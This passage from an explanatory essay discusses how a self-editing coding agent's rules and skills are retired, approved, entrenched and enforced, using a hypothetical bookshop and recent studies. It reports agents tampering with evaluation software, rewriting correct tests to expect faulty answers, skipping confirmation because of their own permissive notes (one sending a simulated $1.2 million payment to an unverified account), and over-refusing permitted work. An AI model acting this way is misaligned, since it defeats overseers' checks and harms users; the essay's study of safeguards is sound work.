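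*SKILLFORGE* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses success rates, but protects skills that have had little use or a good record. A new skill starts on trial and can't be retired until the agent has used it a minimum number of times. Suppose a skill's real success rate is 60 percent and the system retires skills whose measured rate falls below 40 percent. The chance that the skill falls below that line by bad luck is 16 percent after two uses and about 2 percent after twenty.

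Skills with a high success rate over enough uses become "stable". A stable skill has to lose that status before the system can retire it, though both steps can happen in the same review. Stable status shouldn't be permanent, because 57.2 percent of the retired skills in the study's records had once been stable. Ge and colleagues attribute this to skills becoming obsolete as the model improves through training. Their method also attributes a task's whole result to every skill retrieved for it, so a sound skill can lose its place because the agent often retrieves it alongside a bad one.

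*From Memory to Skills* (2026) describes a similar trial period and estimates a skill's reliability as

$$\eta = \frac{\text{successes} + 1}{\text{trials} + 2}$$

An untested skill starts with a score of one half, and one success raises it only to two thirds. The system archives a skill after repeated failures, a negative measured effect or rejection by the user. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a stricter standard, allowing a skill to be removed as harmful only when even the upper confidence bound on its usefulness is below zero. The standard also protects new skills until there is enough evidence to calculate that bound. The paper warns that a hard limit on the library's size would undo this protection by removing the lowest-ranked skills regardless of the evidence.

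Each criterion has its own way of removing something the bookshop needs:

| Reason for removal | What the bookshop could lose |
|---|---|
| The agent often fails when using it | A guide that helps with the hardest repairs |
| The user rejects it | The rule to run all tests, because a programmer disliked waiting |
| Its measured effect is near zero | The ban on testing with real cards, if no test task offers one |
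| The model scores at least 80% without it | The rule on retrying payments, if the model gets everything right except asking the bank first |
| Even an optimistic estimate says it does harm | A backup rule that slows every job and matters only in a rare disaster |

### Why governments seldom run this test

Regulators also try to judge rules by their results, through *retrospective review*. US presidents have ordered such reviews for decades, but Dudley and Ellig report that agencies have evaluated only a small fraction of major rules after issuing them. An agency must analyse a significant new regulation to pass White House review, but an old regulation stays in force even if the agency does not analyse it. Companies that have already paid to comply may also have little reason to seek repeal, since it would help competitors that have not.

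Even a legal duty to review rules may achieve little. The US Regulatory Flexibility Act requires agencies to review rules that significantly affect small businesses. The Mercatus Center, a think tank that generally favours less regulation, notes that in early 2021 the health department could identify only three final actions since 2011 that resulted from these reviews, about 0.7 percent of its rulemakings.

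Agencies' forecasts of a rule's effects are a poor substitute for testing it. Dudley and Ellig cite a government comparison of 47 forecasts with later studies. The forecast ratio of benefits to costs was accurate in 11 cases, too high in 22 and too low in 14.

A reviewer has to estimate what would have happened without the rule, but a national regulation usually leaves nobody outside it for comparison. Sometimes the law creates a comparison by accident. Before the United States deregulated air travel, federal price controls covered flights between states but not flights within one state, and fares on the uncontrolled flights were much lower. Governments can also plan a comparison by starting a rule in some regions before others, or by trying it on a small scale. For many health and safety rules, they can't run a laboratory experiment, whereas the bookshop can repeat a job.

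Manns proposes that each agency's inspector general, an official who audits the agency from within, should regularly compare the real costs and benefits of major regulations. If a regulation did more harm than good, the agency would have to repeal it, change it or justify it again. A bad result would therefore require those who want to keep the rule to defend it, but would not automatically end it. The bookshop could treat rule 23 the same way. If a later version of the date library passes the test on delivery dates, whoever wants to keep the ban would have to give a new reason.

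### The situations that test tasks leave out

Test tasks usually come from work that somebody wanted done, so they may never include a situation in which the agent should refuse. Zhan, Ma and Haddadi (2026), in *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents*, studied how this affects removal tests, using twelve skills for controlling devices such as cameras, locks and heaters. One skill, for a living-room camera, contained instructions for starting a video stream and required the consent of everyone living there.

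A program deleted clauses from each skill one at a time, separately for each of four models. It kept a deletion if the agent still completed authorised requests about as often, which is the usual standard for a successful deletion. It removed more than 94 percent of the clauses, and in 31 of the 48 combinations of skill and model it removed every clause.

The researchers then repeated each request with one fact changed so that the action was no longer allowed, for example by withdrawing a resident's consent. The agents carried out 38 of 432 forbidden actions with the full skills and 265 with the shortened ones. Every shortened skill led to some forbidden actions, though half of the skills had already done so at full length with at least one model.

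The original tests could not have revealed this because no task included a resident who had refused consent. An agent that checks for consent and one that ignores it would produce the same results, however many times the maintainer ran the tests. Cortex's exposure condition would not help either, because the consent rule could be in the agent's context in every run and still make no difference.

Putting the conditions back as text reduced the forbidden actions to 29, nearly all by one model. When a separate program checked the conditions before each action, no forbidden actions occurred. But GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the four models, then completed only 27 of 36 authorised requests, compared with 34 under the full skill, mostly because it refused to propose permitted actions. A test of a safeguard therefore has to measure both forbidden actions and permitted work.

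The bookshop could test its ban on real cards with two payment jobs that differ only in the card available. In one, the agent has a test card. In the other, it has only a card that looks like a real customer's, though the copy of the shop can't charge it. The maintainer would run both jobs with and without the rule and count how often the agent uses the forbidden card. Whoever builds the second job has to know what the rule is meant to prevent, so a safeguard is also harder to test when nobody has recorded the reason for it.

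## Who may change the rules

A removal test can show that a rule makes no measurable difference, but someone still has to decide whether to delete it. If the agent decides, it chooses which of its own restrictions to keep.

### Four powers

Changing an instruction set involves four separate powers:

- to *propose* a rule, which has no effect until someone accepts it
- to *approve* a proposal and so put it into force
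- to *reword* a rule that is already in force
- to *delete* a rule

The bookshop's agent has all four powers. It could safely keep the power to propose changes to any rule, including the rules that bind it, as long as it doesn't overwhelm the programmers with proposals. The other three powers overlap, so withholding only one achieves little. For example, a pin in Hermes Agent stops the agent from deleting a skill but not from rewriting it, so the agent could replace a pinned skill with one meaningless sentence. An agent that approves its own additions can also add exceptions to old rules. Rule 48, for example, lets changes of wording skip the tests that rule 2 requires.

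The kind of edit matters less than whether it *loosens* the rules, which means allowing an action that they used to forbid. If $A_R(s)$ is again the set of actions that rule set $R$ allows in situation $s$, replacing $R$ with $R'$ loosens the rules when

$$A_{R'}(s) \not\subseteq A_R(s) \quad \text{for some situation } s$$

If rule 48 counts as an exception to rule 2, adding it loosened the rules and deleting it would tighten them. A shop that required approval only for deletions would have let the agent add rule 48 without approval and then made it harder to remove. Tightening can also do harm, as rule 23 does when it blocks a security fix. But a programmer is more likely to notice when the agent refuses a job than when it skips a check.

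Zhou and colleagues divide approval further into three decisions. *Validation* establishes whether the evidence for a change extends beyond the case that prompted it, *authorisation* determines who may make the change, and *scoping* determines which users, projects or branches receive it. They write that products often combine these decisions. Even if Rule 48 passed every test the shop has, the agent might not have been entitled to write it.

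An agent can also control approval indirectly. Suppose that, under the note on rule 23, the ban ends once a later version of the date library passes a test on delivery dates. If the agent can edit the test, it can lift the ban. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) therefore recommends leaving approval with an authority that the proposed update cannot modify or replace. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes a system built this way. The agent writes its own rules, but its tools can't reach the program that evaluates them, the saved cases used for testing, or the record of which rules passed. The design assumes that the agent isn't trying to get around it, and it can't detect harm in situations that the saved cases don't cover.

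Zhou and colleagues cite an audit of self-improving agents that found tampering with the evaluation software in several research systems. Some of those edits remained in the line of versions that led to the agent with the best final score.

### Should a person approve deletions?

Chakrabarti advises keeping a person involved because automated deletion, even with recorded reasons, will remove some instructions whose reasons were sound. Spelled out, the argument runs:

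1. Some rules prevent failures that are rare or that no test covers.
2. An agent that judges rules by tests and notes will sometimes delete one of these.
3. A person who reviews the deletions will catch some of the mistakes.
4. Those mistakes would cost more than the reviews do.
5. So a person should approve deletions.

The first two premises are well supported. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, for example, a program that relied on ordinary test tasks deleted most of the conditions that kept devices safe. Whether the other two hold depends on the reviewer.

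Reviewers get tired. If the agent proposes fifty deletions and each takes five minutes to check, the review lasts more than four hours, and the one harmful deletion may be the forty-fifth. Reviewers can also approve by habit. Someone who accepts all fifty without reading them is right 98 percent of the time and may not learn about the mistake for months. Approval has become routine in Tennessee's legislature, which extends nearly all its expiring rules in an annual bill, although the habit there preserves rules instead of deleting them.

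Suppose a share $h$ of proposed deletions is harmful, the reviewer catches a share $c$ of those, and each would have cost $L$. Leaving aside good deletions that the reviewer wrongly rejects, reviewing a proposal is worth its cost $w$ if

$$h\,c\,L > w$$

With $h$ at 2 percent, $c$ at one half and $L$ at \$1,000, a review is worth \$10. Five minutes of a programmer's time might cost \$5, so the review is worth doing. If the reviewer catches only one harmful deletion in ten, the review is worth \$2, which is less than it costs. The shop could measure $c$ by occasionally slipping in a deletion it knows is harmful. It could also review deletions only for rules where $L$ is large, so there would be fewer to read.

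When software does the approving, items can still be approved without a real check. Zhou and colleagues cite a study of a network in which agents had shared more than 1.5 million items. Over 84 percent of the approved items had passed the quality checks with tests that checked nothing.

A reviewer may also know less than the agent. In Chakrabarti's test on real instruction files, a model pruned the files using reconstructed reasons. This led to better compliance than the projects' own rewrites, by 7.2 percentage points where there was no sign that an agent had done the rewriting. But those rewrites cut far more of each file, so the test largely compares heavy cutting with light cutting. It also doesn't test a person who reads the reason while checking a single proposed deletion. The bookshop's programmers may know less than the agent about what happened in past sessions, but they know more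 about the shop's plans. They can better judge whether a danger has passed than whether two rules overlap.

Most published methods involve people very little. Of the 108 methods that Zhou and colleagues surveyed, only five used human judgments as evidence when making or selecting changes to the agent.

### What reviewers want

Reviewers also have interests of their own. US agencies have had limited success in reviewing their own regulations, so Mandel and Carew propose giving the job to an independent Regulatory Improvement Commission. Members of the public would submit regulations for it to examine. Congress would then accept or reject all of the commission's recommendations in a single vote. If Congress voted on each regulation separately, the few people who benefit from each one might save them all.

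This is a proposal, with no evidence of results. The single vote on a package would suit the bookshop badly, because the shop has no lobbies to overcome and would gain little from it, while one harmful deletion could pass along with twenty good ones. The proposal's division of labour is more useful, since the people who suggest candidates, the body that examines them and the body that decides are all separate from the agency that wrote the rules. The shop could let any programmer or agent report a rule that gets in the way, have a fresh session of the agent investigate, and leave the decision to a programmer who didn't write the rule.

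*Sunset Legislation in the States*, a study by the economists Brian Baugus and Feler Bose for the Mercatus Center, suggests that legislatures have a further motive for reviewing old laws and agencies. Many state legislatures meet only part of the year and know less than the agencies they oversee. Those agencies also answer to the governor and hear from interest groups. An agency that will close unless legislators vote to renew it has to take their wishes seriously. Baugus and Bose conclude that sunset review is best understood as a bargaining tool that gives legislatures influence over agencies.

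That would explain why reviews end so few agencies. In several of the states they studied, most of the laws and agencies under review continued, many with changes. Reviews that end few agencies may therefore still have an effect, but that effect may have little to do with removing useless rules. Whoever can let a rule lapse can also bargain over what it requires, and Idaho's governor gained similar power when the state's rules were about to expire. An agent that decides which of its own rules to renew would have that influence over all of them, even if it couldn't write new ones.

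### Entrenchment

Constitutions deal with a similar problem by making some provisions harder to change than ordinary law. Lawyers call this *entrenchment*. An ordinary US federal law needs a majority in both houses of Congress and normally the president's signature. A constitutional amendment usually needs a two-thirds vote in both houses and approval by three quarters of the states. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would affect certain principles, including human dignity.

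A special procedure for changing rules gives little protection if an ordinary vote can change the procedure. The US Constitution avoids this problem because its amendment rules can be changed only by amendment. Similarly, the file that records who may edit an agent's rules must be at least as hard to edit as the rules it protects.

Entrenchment protects bad provisions as well as good ones. Until 1808, the US Constitution barred any amendment that would let Congress ban the import of enslaved people. The national ban on alcohol became part of the Constitution in 1919, and repealing it took another amendment, in 1933.

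*Layered Mutability* (2026) compares the file in which an agent describes itself to a constitution. People can change how they describe themselves without behaving any differently, but if an agent reads such a file in every session, an edit can change its behaviour at once. The bookshop could entrench part of its instruction set by dividing it into three tiers:

| Tier | Example | What the agent may do | Who must approve a change |
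|---|---|---|---|
| Working notes | "The warehouse tests take ten minutes." | Write, reword and delete | Nobody |
| Shared rules | Rule 2, on running the tests | Propose any change | One programmer |
| Safety rules | Rules 12, 18 and 27, on customers' cards, backups and deleting customer records | Report a problem | Two programmers |

The tiers direct the programmers' attention to the rules where a mistake would do the most harm. Zhou and colleagues likewise recommend stricter checks for changes whose errors would spread further. The third tier matches Chakrabarti's advice to exclude safety-relevant instructions from automated deletion.

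*Loosely-Structured Software* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) also sorts an agent's files into tiers, but by how often they change. Core skills go in a tier that agents read often and rarely rewrite. Moving a file between tiers is an explicit step. In the bookshop, turning a working note into a shared rule would count as a proposal. A component in the paper's design, the Evolver, presents each edit as a separate patch, with a statement of what it should change and a way to undo it, so that a reviewer has a specific claim to check.

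### A note that narrows a safety rule

Suppose the agent asks a programmer before deleting a folder of old screenshots, and the programmer tells it not to bother asking. The agent saves a working note: "Don't ask for confirmation before deletions." The tiers allow this, and rule 27, which requires the agent to ask before deleting any customer record, is unchanged. A week later, another programmer asks the agent to clear up duplicate customer records, and it deletes them without asking for confirmation.

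Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens in *The Memory Trap*. Agents did minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to ask, and the agent then wrote a note for future sessions. In a fresh session, the agent received a task with much higher stakes. If it looked into the details, it would find a reason to check with the user. It also had standing instructions to be careful with risky or irreversible actions. The table shows how often five Claude models went ahead without checking in 100 coding scenarios. The middle column is for agents that received the full record of the earlier session instead of a note.

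| Model | No memory | Full record | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.6% | 33.2% | 81.3% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.4% | 11.4% | 49.4% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.5% | 9.0% | 38.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Fable 5 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 5.0% |

In one case, Sonnet 4.6's note came from deleting some benchmark results. With that note, the agent sent a simulated payment run of about \$1.2 million to an unverified account in all ten attempts, whereas it raised the problem every time without the note.

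Approving the wording of each note would not be enough. Reading the notes would catch many of them, since a model that compared 599 notes with the original requests rated 93 percent as broader than what the user had said. But notes it rated as narrower led to unsafe actions nearly as often as the broadest ones (79.1 against 86.0 percent), and the full records, which didn't broaden the request at all, also made agents less careful.

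Liang and colleagues designed the scenarios to provoke this failure, so the rates don't show how often it happens in practice. The standing instruction was also vaguer than rule 27, which might hold up better. Still, the result exposes a weakness in the tiers, which protect the wording of a safety rule but not the behaviour it is meant to ensure.

Liang and colleagues suggest storing each note with the task, the occasion and the person who gave permission. They also suggest that the software ask the user before taking an irreversible action based on a remembered preference, and that developers test any remedy by what agents do rather than by what their notes contain. The bookshop could follow the last suggestion by running its paired tests for safety rules with the agent's current notes loaded.

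Those tests need protection too. In another of the experiments, agents spent ten sessions updating tests that really were out of date. They then encountered correct tests that had caught a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave unknown users an administrator's rights. In 3.2 percent of attempts without memory, and 82.3 percent with its own notes, Sonnet 5 changed the test so that it no longer detected the fault. Across all five models, most of the altered tests still ran the same check but expected the faulty answer. An agent with such notes could remove the evidence for a safety rule without editing the rule, so the tests behind safety rules belong in the third tier.

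### A safety rule that does harm

Rule 18 tells the agent to back up the customers table before changing it. Suppose the shop starts letting customers have their details erased. The agent backs up the table and then deletes the customer's record, so the shop has a new copy of the details it promised to erase. The rule was sensible when the programmers wrote it, and the agent may be the first to notice the problem.

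Under the tiers, the agent can only report the problem. The report is an argument for weakening a safeguard, so the programmers should ask for evidence as well as a plausible explanation, just as a maintainer should confirm a failure before adding a rule. Here the agent can show them a backup that still contains an erased customer's data. Two programmers can then add an exception.

Waiting for the programmers does little damage in this case, because they can delete the extra copies later. Waiting would be much worse if, in the middle of the night, a safety rule stopped the agent from closing a checkout that was charging customers twice. The programmers could prepare for such cases by permitting one safe fallback, such as taking the checkout offline, or by naming someone who can suspend a safety rule for a day. If the suspension ends automatically, the rule returns even if everyone forgets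 about it, unlike a rule with a sunset date, which lapses if nobody remembers to renew it.

### Undoing a change

Approval matters less when a mistake is easy to reverse. Lin and colleagues note in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that a maintainer can exactly undo edits to text but not changes to a model's internal parameters. This is a reason to keep an agent's lessons in files.

However, restoring a file doesn't always restore the behaviour. *Layered Mutability* points out that any other notes the agent wrote while the bad rule was in force will remain. If the bookshop deletes rule 48, a working note such as "wording changes go straight to release" could still cause the same behaviour. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which removing the original harmful skills recovered only part of the lost performance, because later skills had inherited their errors. The longer a bad rule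 stays, the more there is to undo, so a shop that lets the agent edit its notes freely still needs to review them fairly soon.

To find what a rule has influenced, the maintainer needs its *provenance*, a record of where it came from and what came from it. Some products keep part of this record. According to Zhou and colleagues, GitHub Copilot stores a citation with each fact it remembers about a project and checks the fact against the current version of the software before using it. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) proposes recording every change to an agent's rules in the same log as its actions, somewhat like the ledger in Hermes. A maintainer could then replay a session as it was before the change and see where the agent's behaviour diverged. The paper suggests this use but doesn't test it.

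A complete log makes it safer to let an agent approve its own minor changes, but it can't bring back money sent to the wrong account. The agent still needs permission before changing a rule that guards against something irreversible.

### Prohibitions outside the text

A written prohibition works only if the model follows it every time. If the agent obeys rule 12 on 999 occasions out of 1,000, the chance that it uses a real customer's card at least once in 1,000 payment tests is

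$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

A larger file, a contradictory note or a lost instruction can raise that chance further.

Anthropic recommends instruction files for guidance and settings for enforcement, because Claude Code applies its settings whatever the model does. An organisation's central instructions are still guidance. The organisation can install a central CLAUDE.md on all its employees' machines, and developers can't exclude it with the setting that excludes other instruction files. But they can prevent it from loading by starting a session with all CLAUDE.md files turned off. For prohibitions, Anthropic recommends centrally managed settings, which can deny the agent particular permissions.

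A prohibition is suitable for enforcement if a program can recognise the forbidden action and a single breach would do serious harm. Rule 27 qualifies because the database can block the deletion of a customer record until a programmer confirms it. For rule 12, the shop can go further and keep real card details out of the test system, so the agent can't misuse them there. Neither safeguard depends on what the agent has written in its notes. "Be careful with customer data" doesn't qualify because no program can check whether the agent was careful.

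The agent must not be able to change how its rules are enforced. If it can edit the settings file or the script that blocks an action, it can again delete the rule. Enforcement also makes a bad rule worse. An agent that reads rule 23 might recognise that an urgent security fix deserves an exception, or at least ask, but a hook that blocks every upgrade of the date library would stop the fix. Hooks and denied permissions can accumulate like any other rules, and the agent can't tell from a blocked action why somebody blocked it. Each hook or denied permission therefore needs a recorded reason and a named person who can lift it.
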